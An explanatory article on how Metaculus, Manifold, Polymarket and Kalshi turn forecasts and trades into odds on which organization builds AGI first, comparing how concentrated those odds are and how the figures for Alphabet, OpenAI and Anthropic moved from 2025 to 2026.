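# Forecasting-platform odds on which organization builds AGI first

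## What are first-to-AGI questions, and how does a crowd's answer become a percentage?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans do. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). People ask who will build it first because that organization would decide, at least for a while, what the system does and who may use it.

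A first-to-AGI question lists organizations as possible answers, and participants say how likely each one is to reach AGI before the others. Websites called forecasting platforms host these questions, and the four relevant here are Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. Metaculus polls its users for probabilities and combines the replies. The other three are prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an outcome occurs, and the price serves as the probability. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

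### Metaculus: forecasts without stakes

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, whose users buy and stake nothing. According to Metaculus' public explainer, *Less Noise, More Truth*, they take part for the leaderboards, for tournament prizes and medals, and for the satisfaction of being right. To answer a yes/no question, users drag a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a question with several options, they divide 100% among the options. Once the outcome is known, forecasters score better the higher the probability they gave the correct option. Under Metaculus' scoring rule, the best strategy is to enter the probability one actually believes.

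The headline figure is the community prediction, which Metaculus computes from all these entries. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast and orders the forecasts from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. The site then takes the weighted median. To find it, the site sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and stops at the forecast that takes the running total past half of the total weight.

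With 98 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 18 times as much as the one halfway down the list from newest to oldest, and the newest twelve hold half of the total weight. A dozen people who change their minds together can therefore move the percentage a long way, but one eccentric newcomer cannot. A Metaculus employee explains in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* that the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. If nobody makes a new forecast on a question for six months, the latest one keeps its top weight throughout.

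Metaculus illustrates the median with three invented forecasters on a five-day question, leaving out the weights for simplicity. Alex predicts 80% throughout. Bailey predicts 60% and withdraws at the end of the third day. Cedar joins on the second day and predicts 20%.

| Day | Standing forecasts | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 60% | 70% |
| 2 and 3 | 80%, 60%, 20% | 60% |
| 4 and 5 | 80%, 20% | 50% |

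If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the figure on the second day would still have been 60%, because a median doesn't depend on how far away the extreme values are. On the fourth day the figure drops ten points because Bailey has left, although nobody has changed their opinion. Small crowds are prone to such shifts, so a first-to-AGI percentage may move without any news to explain it.

By default, the site also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. On a question about next month's inflation figure, this removes old forecasts within days. The Metaculus first-to-AGI question runs from August 2025 to the end of 2075, so a forecast entered on the first day can remain until the summer of 2030. Old forecasts get little weight, which offsets this, but only as long as new ones keep coming in. The figure excludes automated forecasters unless otherwise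 noted on the page.

When a question has several options, Metaculus takes the median forecast for each one, then rescales the medians to total 100%, because they may not do so on their own. Suppose three people divide 100% among three companies as 50/30/20, 20/50/30 and 30/20/50. The median for each company is 30%, so the three medians total 90%. Rescaling gives each company a third.

### Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi: prices

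Traders on a prediction market don't have to state a probability, because the price implies one. Suppose a share pays 1 if Anthropic is first to AGI and 0 if anyone else is, and it trades at 0.26. If the true probability is p, the share is worth p on average, so a buyer's expected gain is p − 0.26. That gain is zero when p is 26%, so someone who thinks 26% is about right has no reason to buy or sell, and in that sense the price implies a probability of 26%.

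A trader who puts Anthropic's chance at 35% has a reason to buy "Yes" shares. A hundred of them cost 26 and are worth 35 on average by that trader's estimate, an expected gain of 9. A trader who puts the chance at 15% can buy "No" shares, which pay 1 if Anthropic is not first. Each costs about 0.74 and is worth 0.85 by that trader's estimate. Buying "Yes" shares pushes their price up, and buying "No" shares pushes it down. The price settles when the traders still willing to put in money no longer find it worthwhile to move it further.

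How a purchase moves the price depends on the platform's trading system. Polymarket uses an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell. If a buyer takes every share offered at $0.26, the next buyer must pay the next-lowest asking price, perhaps $0.28. The displayed percentage is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are $0.34 and $0.40, the site displays 37%, even though nobody has offered to trade at $0.37. When the gap exceeds $0.10, the site instead displays the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

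Traders' offers set the first price on Polymarket. If one person offers $0.60 for a Yes share and another offers $0.40 for a No share, the offers total a dollar, so Polymarket pairs them and creates one share of each kind. The winner will collect the whole dollar. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes the same pairing of two users on opposite sides. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of Kalshi's prices, notes that Kalshi has operated since 2021 and was the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Kalshi quotes contracts in cents, so 26¢ reads directly as 26%.

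That reading is an approximation. A Yes and a No on the same question should together cost exactly a dollar, but Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* lists reasons they may not: fees, thin trading on one side, traders who hold a position as insurance, and limits on how much people can invest. It also says that a very large trader can pull a price away from its fair value.

Manifold differs in two ways. First, its currency, mana, has no cash value, and every new user gets 1,000 for free. Second, traders don't have to wait for another person to take the other side. Their trades go first to other users' standing offers, then to an automated market maker, a program that always accepts trades and raises its price as people buy. A bet moves the percentage further when there is less mana available to trade against. In a poorly funded market, a single enthusiast can shift the odds by several points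 in an afternoon, until someone else sees a profit in shifting them back.

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, so the site has several first-to-AGI questions with different lists of companies and different rules. The person who wrote a question normally also decides its outcome, and moderators overrule them only in exceptional cases.

### One question with many options, or many questions

Metaculus introduced its multiple-choice format for subjects where exactly one option will occur, such as the winner of a presidential election. First-to-AGI questions fit this format if the list includes a residual option, such as "Other", for organizations it does not name. Since exactly one option must occur, the probabilities have to total 100%, and the site rejects a forecast that does not. A user whose entries total 98.5%, for example, can click "Auto-sum" to have the site distribute the missing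 1.5% proportionally.

In a market, traders seeking profit keep the total near 1. Suppose four options cover every possibility and their Yes shares trade at 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, a total of 1.05. A trader can buy one No share on each for 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, a total of 2.95. Exactly one option will win, so three of the four No shares will pay 1 each, and the trader will collect 3.00 whichever option wins. Traders who notice this guaranteed profit of 0.05 buy No shares until it disappears, which brings the total of the Yes prices back towards 1.

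The percentages for yes/no questions on separate pages don't have to total 100%. On Metaculus, each question has its own median, drawn from whoever answered it, and Metaculus warns that even when it groups related yes/no questions on one page, nothing forces their figures to total 100%. The events may also overlap or all fail to happen. "Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2030?" and "Will Google announce AGI before 2030?" could both resolve Yes or both resolve No, so their percentages could add up to 30% or 150% without anyone having made a mistake.

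The format is not always obvious, especially on Manifold, where the author of a multiple-choice question decides whether its answers must total 100% or can move independently. If they move independently, an organization at 30% may have no lead. Adding up the percentages is a quick way to check which format a question uses.

### Who, when, and who says so

News reports often put three different kinds of odds side by side, as a column in The Information did in late 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Manifold's traders put the chance of AGI arriving before 2036 at about 50%, and two Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop it first. These odds are for different questions, so OpenAI's odds don't contradict Google DeepMind's lead.

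A list of AGI questions on Metaculus from around the middle of 2026 included three different kinds. "Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?" had 98 forecasters. The question of when the first general AI system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" had about 1,900, roughly twenty times as many, and their median answer was November 2030. A third question, which had already resolved as No, asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it.

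The odds that a particular organization builds AGI first depend partly on when forecasters expect AGI to arrive. A forecaster might think AGI is as likely to arrive before 2031 as after, and give OpenAI a 30% chance of winning an early race but only a 10% chance of winning a late one, because a current lead fades over time. OpenAI's overall chance is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%. If the forecaster becomes 80% confident in an early arrival, OpenAI's chance rises to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%, even though nothing has changed at OpenAI. Multiplying a company's overall chance of being first by the chance of AGI before some year therefore doesn't reliably give the chance that the company builds AGI first before that year.

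Announcing AGI is also a separate event from building it first. A company can announce AGI it doesn't have, keep quiet about AGI it does have for legal or commercial reasons, or truthfully announce AGI after another organization has already built it. Announcement questions also usually have a deadline, often the end of a calendar year, which lowers the percentage. An 11% chance that OpenAI announces AGI within a year could mean that OpenAI is the clear favourite to build it first or a long shot.

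### On the question page

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is a typical first-to-AGI question page. In a November 2025 copy, the leading options listed under the title are Alphabet at 34.6%, OpenAI at 21.2% and Anthropic at 18.2%. Those three total 74.0%, and answers further down the list account for the other 26%. The page also shows the number of forecasters, 61 at that time, and a timeline of how the percentages have moved. The question opened on 7 August 2025 and closes on 31 December 2075, so the 34.6% is a forecast about the next half-century.

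Visitors most easily skip the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding a question's outcome. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the criteria even where the background text on the same page conflicts with them. If the facts remain unclear, they can declare the question Ambiguous, and if the facts are clear but the question is faulty, they can annul it. In either case, nobody receives a score. Questions vary a good deal in what counts as AGI and what counts as being first.

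On Manifold, a question's author can make the rules as loose as they like. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* pays out according to who is ahead on a certain date, even if nobody has built AGI, though in most other respects it resembles a first-to-AGI question. In an April 2025 copy, OpenAI was at 32%, with eight other answers below it. The author wrote careful provisions for mergers and takeovers, but promised to pick the winner by "my subjective judgement" of whichever models they could get access to, so anyone who bought OpenAI shares was betting partly on the author's opinion of those models.

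## Who is favoured, and how concentrated are the odds?

Metaculus forecasters think Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, is the most likely to build AGI first, but they think it about twice as likely that someone else will. In June 2026 they gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% and "Other" 10.5%. The remaining 8.4% was split between two options that Metaculus did not name, listing them only as "2 others". These figures appeared in a list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*

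*Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* is the closest counterpart on Manifold. In a copy from 24 November 2025, the option shared by OpenAI and Microsoft led with 29%. Google had 24% and Anthropic 12%.

| Option | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 33.1% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 26.4% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 21.6% | 29% (with Microsoft) |
| xAI or another AI venture led by Elon Musk | not shown | 10% |
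| Meta, the owner of Facebook | not shown | 6% |
| Residual option | 10.5% ("Other") | 10% ("Another specific company") |
| A government or coalition of governments | not shown | 9% |
| A university, non-profit or independent researcher | not shown | 0.7% |
| Two options without names | 8.4% together | none |
| Participants | 78 | 60 |

The Metaculus column may already be out of date. A later copy of the site's question list shows 98 forecasters but no percentages, so at least twenty people joined after June. Metaculus gives recent forecasts the most weight, and if those twenty forecasts are the newest of the 98, they carry about 70% of the total weight. The community prediction could have changed a lot even if none of the earlier 78 changed their forecasts.

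### The effective number of contenders

A favourite at 33% might face two strong rivals or twenty weak ones. The effective number of contenders distinguishes these cases. It equals one divided by the sum of the options' squared probabilities. Four organizations at 25% each give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.0625), which is 4. If one had 97% and the other three had 1% each, the result would be 1.06. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament.

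The sum of the squares is also the chance that two independent races with the same odds would have the same winner.

For Metaculus in June 2026, splitting the 8.4% evenly between the two unnamed options gives each of them 4.2%. The sum is then:

0.331² + 0.264² + 0.216² + 0.105² + 0.042² + 0.042² = 0.2405

One divided by 0.2405 is 4.16, so the race was about as open as one among four equally strong organizations. Splitting the 8.4% evenly between the two unnamed options is a guess, but it hardly affects the result, which would be 4.10 if one option had the whole 8.4%. Squaring shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones, so Alphabet alone accounts for nearly half of the sum of squares and the two unnamed options for about 1.5%.

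Manifold's eight prices total 100.7%. Dividing each by 1.007 brings the total to 100% and lowers OpenAI and Microsoft from 29% to 28.8% and Google from 24% to 23.8%. The squares of the eight adjusted shares total 0.185, so the effective number of contenders is 1/0.185, or 5.4.

The favourite had 33% on Metaculus and 29% on Manifold. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic were the top three on both platforms, with a combined 81% on Metaculus and 65% on Manifold. Two companies were enough to pass 50% on each platform. Alphabet and Anthropic together had 59.5% on Metaculus, and OpenAI and Alphabet had 52.6% on Manifold.

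### One "Other" or many?

The calculation above treats "Other" as a single organization with a 10.5% chance, but it is a category that can include many. If n equally likely organizations share that 10.5%, each has a 10.5% ÷ n chance, and the sum of their squared probabilities is 0.011 ÷ n instead of 0.011. Dividing "Other" among more organizations therefore lowers the total sum of squares and raises the effective number of contenders.

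FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* assesses six young companies that aim to build AGI: SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Ineffable, Yann LeCun's AMI and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop. If those six shared the 10.5% equally, the effective number on Metaculus would rise from 4.2 to 4.3. If countless tiny contenders shared it, the number would reach 4.4, the maximum possible without changing the other options. Equal shares are unlikely, however. FutureSearch forecasts that three of the six will not reach the AI frontier, the level of the most capable models, until the mid to late 2030s, so a forecaster who agreed and expected AGI before then would give those three very little probability.

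The choice of how to count everyone else matters much more on Manifold, because 35% of the probability there lies outside the top three, compared with 19% on Metaculus. The table shows the effective number of contenders under four counting methods.

| Treatment of everyone outside the top three | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One single rival | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| One contender per listed option | 4.2 | 5.4 |
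| The same, but with the residual option split among very many | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Very many tiny contenders | 4.4 | 6.5 |

Manifold's odds are more concentrated than Metaculus' in the first row and less concentrated in the other three. The first row is the least realistic, since it treats Meta, xAI, every government and every university as one team, but it shows that effective numbers can mislead when compared across pages with different lists of options. The top-three share doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same however one divides the rest.

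Splitting or merging a large option changes the effective number more than any treatment of "Other" does. In April 2025, Manifold's question about who would lead the AGI race at the end of that year had OpenAI at 32% and Microsoft, listed separately, at 6%. The effective number for its nine options was 5.5. Merging Microsoft with OpenAI, as the human-level AGI market does, would have lowered it to 4.6 without any trader changing their view.

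### Why Metaculus and Manifold disagree

Some of the disagreement between the platforms could be due to timing, because the two columns in the first table are seven months apart and the companies' fortunes changed a good deal in that time. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable through the autumn of 2025, then Google became the frontrunner, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers.

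An older set of Metaculus figures removes that difference. It appears in the list beside RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), a user-written Metaculus question with the same title as the one above. The copy used here dates from about 21 November 2025, about three days before the Manifold copy. The crowds were also nearly the same size, with 61 forecasters on Metaculus and 60 traders on Manifold. The Manifold prices below are rescaled to total 100%.

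| | Metaculus, about 21 November 2025 | Manifold, 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 35.2% | 23.8% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 28.8% (with Microsoft) |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Everyone else | 25.6% | 35.5% |

Part of the gap in concentration between Metaculus and Manifold comes from comparing different dates. The top-three share was 81.1% on Metaculus in June 2026 and 64.5% on Manifold in November 2025, a gap of 16.6 points. In November 2025 the Metaculus share was 74.4%, so the gap in the same month was 9.9 points.

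In the same week, Alphabet led OpenAI by almost 14 points on Metaculus and trailed it by 5 on Manifold, so the dates do not explain why the platforms had different favourites. Among the three leading companies, the odds were equally concentrated on both platforms, with an effective number of 2.7 when the three are rescaled to 100%. Manifold's overall odds were more spread out only because its traders gave higher odds to organizations outside the top three.

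Part of the disagreement about OpenAI may come from the list of options. Manifold's "OpenAI/Microsoft" option wins if either company gets there first, whereas the Metaculus option covers OpenAI alone. The Manifold market had no separate price for Microsoft, but Microsoft's 6% in the market about the end of 2025 provides a rough estimate. Subtracting 6 points from the 28.8% for OpenAI and Microsoft leaves about 23%, close to the 21.5% on Metaculus. Moving those points to everyone other than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would give that group over 41% on Manifold, against about 26% on Metaculus. On this estimate, the two crowds roughly agreed about OpenAI but disagreed about how to divide the remaining probability between Google and Anthropic and the outsiders. The 6% is seven months older and comes from a different question, so the correction could be several points too large or too small.

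The closing dates differ even more than the options. Metaculus' question stays open until the end of 2075, while Manifold's closes at the end of 2029. If nobody has revealed human-level AGI by then, Manifold's market pays out on whoever has made the most progress towards it. This fallback may well decide the market, because the median forecast on Metaculus' much larger question about the date of AGI falls after Manifold's deadline. It was December 2032 in June 2026 and November 2030 in the later copy, though the two sites use different tests for AGI.

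Manifold's earlier deadline cannot explain the extra probability it gave outsiders. An early deadline should favour the companies already in front, since newcomers have less time to catch up. Manifold's odds should therefore have been more concentrated than Metaculus', but they were less concentrated. If the Manifold market ran until 2075, the gap between the platforms would probably be wider. The deadline might explain why the platforms had different favourites, because a current lead matters more over the next four years than over the next fifty, and Alphabet's cash reserves would help it keep competing for the longer period. The odds are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

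How each platform combines opinions also affects how concentrated the odds are. Suppose five forecasters put a newcomer's chance at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The average is 9.2%, but Metaculus uses the median, which is 3%, so the two optimists have little effect there. When most options outside the top three have a few enthusiasts like this, their medians are low and the medians for all the options total less than 100%. Rescaling the total to 100% then adds the missing probability mostly to the leaders. On Manifold, the same two optimists can buy shares in the newcomer and raise its price.

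Sceptics could push the price back down, but they have little incentive to do so. With "Another specific company" at 10%, a "No" share costs about 0.90. A trader who was certain that no such company would win could expect to make 0.10 on it, or 11%, but would have to wait until the end of 2029 for the money. A trader who put the chance at 5% would expect half as much. Long shots can therefore stay overpriced for years. This doesn't happen to every long shot, since traders had sold the option for universities, non-profits and independent researchers down to 0.7%.

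This market had little play money at stake, with a total of 4,670 mana shown on its page, less than Manifold gives to five new users. One trader bet 50 mana against OpenAI and complained of "people bullish on OpenAI for no reason at all", and another wrote that the market "deserves more liquidity". OpenAI's lead may therefore reflect the habits of a few dozen people more than the opinion of Manifold's traders as a whole. The Information reported that two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite at about the same time.

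The copies make it possible to separate some of the causes. The difference in dates accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in the top-three share, and the size of the crowd accounts for none of it. Grouping OpenAI with Microsoft in one option may account for most of the disagreement over OpenAI. The effects of the deadline, the wording and the method of combining opinions can't be separated, because the two platforms differ in all three.

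### Neighbouring questions

Another Manifold market offers a rough check on the top-three share. In April 2026, its 88 traders put the chance that AGI will come from a company that mainly sells access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model, usually for a fee, at 67%. The question lists OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic as examples. The 67% is close to the 65% that the three had in the human-level AGI market and well below the 81% on Metaculus. It also covers smaller companies that sell access to their models, which suggests a lower figure for the three alone. But some traders may doubt that Google qualifies, since selling a model is hardly its primary product, and their doubts would make the 67% an underestimate for the three.

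In May 2026 the three companies had a larger share of a much narrower contest, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, with a public leaderboard of verified scores. OpenAI had 32%, Anthropic 26%, Google 23% and "Other" 18%. After rescaling, the top three had 82%, almost exactly their share on Metaculus a month later, and the effective number of contenders was 3.8. The similarity is suggestive, but the market had only 22 traders, and its creator was inclined to count only fairly plain language models. That would lower the chances of "Other" by excluding outsiders who build software around somebody else's model.

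Manifold's traders may not distinguish much between being first to AGI and being ahead now. In April 2025, the human-level AGI market had OpenAI and Microsoft at 31%, Google at 20% and Anthropic at 16%. That same month, the market on who would be ahead at the end of 2025 had OpenAI at 32%, Google at 17% and Anthropic at 14%. The AGI market could run for almost five years and the other for less than nine months, yet the figures for Google and Anthropic differ by no more than three points. Either traders expected the current leaders to stay ahead, or they answered the harder question about AGI by looking at the current rankings.

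Markets on whether a company will announce AGI cannot supply the missing percentages, even when they cover the same companies. In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's *AI singularity props*, a collection of separate bets with only 11 traders, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each had a 14% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind had 12%. More than one of these bets could pay out, so an effective number calculated from them would be meaningless.

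A Kalshi market on the trading site Solflare, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, put the chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030 at 71% in June 2026. The market names no companies, but it could be used to set an upper limit on one company's odds of being first if Kalshi also had a contract for that company with the same deadline and rules. If that contract traded at 40¢, implying a 40% chance, the company would be first in at most 40/71, or 56%, of the cases in which any company announces AGI before 2030. The share would be lower if the company sometimes announced after another one. Kalshi's late-2025 odds on OpenAI can't be used for this calculation because they covered only the following year.

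## How have the odds moved between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic?

Anthropic's odds have moved the most among the three leading companies. On Metaculus they rose from 17.7% in November 2025 to 26.4% in June 2026, putting it ahead of OpenAI and second to Alphabet. On Manifold they had fallen over the preceding seven months, from 16% to 12%. OpenAI's odds changed by no more than two percentage points on either platform.

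| Platform and date | OpenAI | Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic | Everyone else | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 4 April 2025 | 31% (with Microsoft) | 20% | 16% | 33% | 51 |
| Manifold, 24 November 2025 | 29% (with Microsoft) | 24% | 12% | 36% | 60 |
| Metaculus, probably 14 November 2025 | 21.2% | 34.6% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 61 |
| Metaculus, 21 November 2025 | 21.5% | 35.2% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 61 |
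| Metaculus, 31 March 2026 | 21.5% | 33.3% | 20.5% | 24.7% | not known |
| Metaculus, 7 June 2026 | 21.6% | 33.1% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 78 |

The Manifold rows and the Metaculus rows don't form a single series, because the two crowds disagreed even in the same month.

### November 2023: could Microsoft inherit the lead?

For 2023 there are traders' comments but no prices. In November of that year, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft moved to hire him. On Manifold's market about who would lead the AGI race at the end of 2025, a trader wrote that the answer a week earlier would have been OpenAI, "hands down", but was now Microsoft, because most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow Altman there. The trader thought Google and Meta were "late to the game", and that the best ideas and engineering would decide the race because every large company had enough computing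 power. If that is right, a company could lose its lead within a week if its staff left.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a blog post on prediction markets, a first plan to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI fell apart, a second succeeded, and the two sides agreed on three new board members. Reuters had reported that a breakthrough in a model called Q* led to his firing. Traders seemed to think that Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the firing.

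Under the rules of the market on the end-of-2025 leader, the buyer gets the credit when one company acquires another. If Microsoft had bought OpenAI, OpenAI's share of the odds would have passed to Microsoft, even if the same engineers had kept doing the same work.

Astral Codex Ten also describes a chart on which one of the OpenAI markets seemed to decline gradually from October to late November. On Manifold, the probability had held steady and then collapsed on the day of the firing. A series with only a few dated points can mislead in the same way. For example, Anthropic's rise on Metaculus between 31 March and 7 June 2026 could have been gradual or could have happened in one afternoon.

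### Manifold in 2025: Google up, Anthropic down

Between April and November 2025, Google gained four points in Manifold's human-level AGI market, Anthropic lost four, and OpenAI and Microsoft lost two. The largest change was Meta's rise from 1.2% to 6%. xAI lost two points, and the other options barely moved. Prices don't show which company gained at another's expense, so Anthropic's lost points could have gone to Meta as easily as to Google. The market has so little play money in it that one determined buyer could have caused Meta's entire rise.

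Before April, one trader commented on Manifold that Anthropic was poaching OpenAI's talent "seemingly every second". That was a reason to expect Anthropic's price to rise, but it then fell by a quarter.

Google's lead on benchmarks cannot by itself explain why traders gave it 20% in April and 24% in November, because it had just taken the lead both times. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new record on the index on 31 March 2025, four days before the April prices, beating OpenAI's best model by about two points. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, six days before the November prices, and again scored higher than any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, this time beating OpenAI's best by about three points. Traders may have been more impressed because Google had done it again, or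 the difference in odds may be noise.

### Metaculus: where Anthropic's gain came from

Anthropic's gain on Metaculus came in two stages. The figures below are percentage points.

| | 21 November to 31 March | 31 March to 7 June | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +2.8 | +5.9 | +8.7 |
| Alphabet | −1.9 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Everyone else | −0.9 | −5.8 | −6.7 |

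In the first stage, most of the loss that offset Anthropic's gain was Alphabet's. Anthropic's gain in the second stage was twice as large and took about half as long. Alphabet's odds barely changed in that stage, while organizations outside the top three together lost nearly six points. Anthropic passed OpenAI because its odds rose while OpenAI's stayed flat in both stages.

It is still unclear what the forecasters changed their minds about, because the options must total 100% and a change of view about one alters the percentages of the others. Two simple cases show how much of the movement a single change could explain. In the first, forecasters become less confident in organizations outside the three leaders and move the 6.7 points to the leaders in proportion to what each already had. In the second, they become more confident in Anthropic, and the percentages for all the other options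 fall by the same proportion.

| | November 2025 | Only outsiders become less likely | Only Anthropic becomes more likely | Actual, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 35.2% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 23.4% | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Everyone else | 25.6% | 18.9% | 22.9% | 18.9% |

A general loss of faith in outsiders would have left Anthropic seven points below its actual figure, and new confidence in Anthropic alone would have left outsiders four points above theirs, so forecasters must have shifted in both ways. OpenAI's odds could have stayed flat because its gain from the outsiders' decline cancelled out its loss from Anthropic's rise.

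An explanation of the whole shift therefore has to cover both the rise of Anthropic and the fall of the outsiders.

### Did model releases move the odds?

The obvious possible explanation for the changes in the odds is news about which company has the strongest models. Epoch AI's scores can be used to compare each company's best released model on the dates of the Metaculus figures.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
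|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 150.5 (GPT-5 Pro) | 146.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| 31 March 2026 | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 157.9 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 155.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 7 June 2026 | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 158.3 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Anthropic's index score rose by 11.4 points over the period, more than either rival's, which fits the rise in its odds. The index is a poor match for the other two companies' odds. OpenAI's score rose by 10.8 points, moving it from second place to first, but its odds didn't change. Google's score rose by less than two points and it dropped from first to third, but Alphabet remained the favourite. The uncertainty in the scores is large (Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170), but it would have to be very lopsided to reverse this pattern.

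The timing also doesn't match, because most of Anthropic's improvement on the index came before 31 March, while most of the rise in its odds came afterwards. Its odds had risen by less than three points by that date, and its score went up by only 2.7 after it.

Rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' comparisons of models' answers, fit the change in odds better. Polymarket runs a monthly market on which company will top the leaderboard. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won every month from February to September, and Google won again in October. OpenAI won none of the fifteen months. Forecasters who judged the companies by this leaderboard would have had good reason to raise Anthropic's odds but no particular reason to raise OpenAI's.

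The leaderboard may also explain the delay. At the start of March 2026, Anthropic had only a 54% chance of finishing the month on top, and Google had 24%, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026). The contest stayed close into April, until the release of Claude Opus 4.7 raised Anthropic's odds to 93.5%. Anthropic's larger gain on Metaculus came that same spring. Perhaps forecasters waited to see whether the lead would last before changing their AGI predictions. They may also have noticed that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from business customers at about that time. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

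Odds on another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open (2025), had started to move earlier. In November 2025 the site asked whose model would top the Arena ranking a year later. By January 2026 Google had 41%, down twelve points in a month, and Anthropic had 13%, up five, though Google was still first on the leaderboard. The odds moved in the same direction as on Metaculus between November and March, but much further. This is to be expected, because a strong new model matters much more to a ranking ten months away than to the race to AGI, which may take years.

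The current lead matters less because leads are short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after March 2023 and that no model since has stayed there much longer than three months. In late 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that traders expected Google to win the AI race of 2026. Anthropic then won eight of the first ten monthly contests. Forecasters who had seen several such reversals could reasonably ignore the latest one, and Alphabet's steady third of the odds suggests that many did. They may have put more weight on longer-lasting advantages, such as money and computing power.

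Gemini 3 Pro came out between the two November figures, if Metaculus' earlier ones do date from 14 November, so comparing them is a small test of how strongly the AGI odds respond to a single model. Alphabet gained 0.6 points and Anthropic lost 0.5, with 61 forecasters on both dates. Both changes are in the direction one would expect after a Google release, but they are tiny, and three days may have been too short for most forecasters to return to the question.

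The release of Claude Fable 5 can't explain why Anthropic's odds reached 26.4%, because the model came out on 9 June 2026, two days after the last Metaculus figures. ProPakistani (2026) reported that it put Anthropic at the top of Epoch's index for the first time since June 2024, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but another version of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

Model releases may also partly explain the outsiders' decline. xAI's Grok 4 was about six points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, and its later Grok 4.3 Beta was twelve points behind in June 2026. But the best Chinese models fell less than a point further behind the leader over the same period, and Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, was within about half a point of Google's best. Metaculus left two of its six options unnamed, so there is no way to check whether the companies that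 fell behind are the ones that lost probability.

The dated odds end before a lot of later news, including OpenAI's statements about AGI in September. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, and within a week Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable. Google, meanwhile, was back at the top of Arena. All three companies had a recent success, so it is unclear from the releases since June how the odds have moved.

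### Does an earlier arrival favour the leaders?

Forecasters might also have favoured the leaders because they expected AGI sooner, which would leave newcomers less time to catch up. Suppose the three leaders have a 90% chance of winning between them if AGI comes early and 55% if it comes late. If p is the chance of an early arrival, then:

leaders' share = p × 90% + (1 − p) × 55% = 55% + 0.35 × p

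If the chance of an early arrival, p, is 55%, the leaders hold 74%, and if p is 75%, they hold 81%. Those match the leaders' actual shares on Metaculus in November 2025 and June 2026, so a rise of twenty percentage points in p would account for the outsiders' entire decline.

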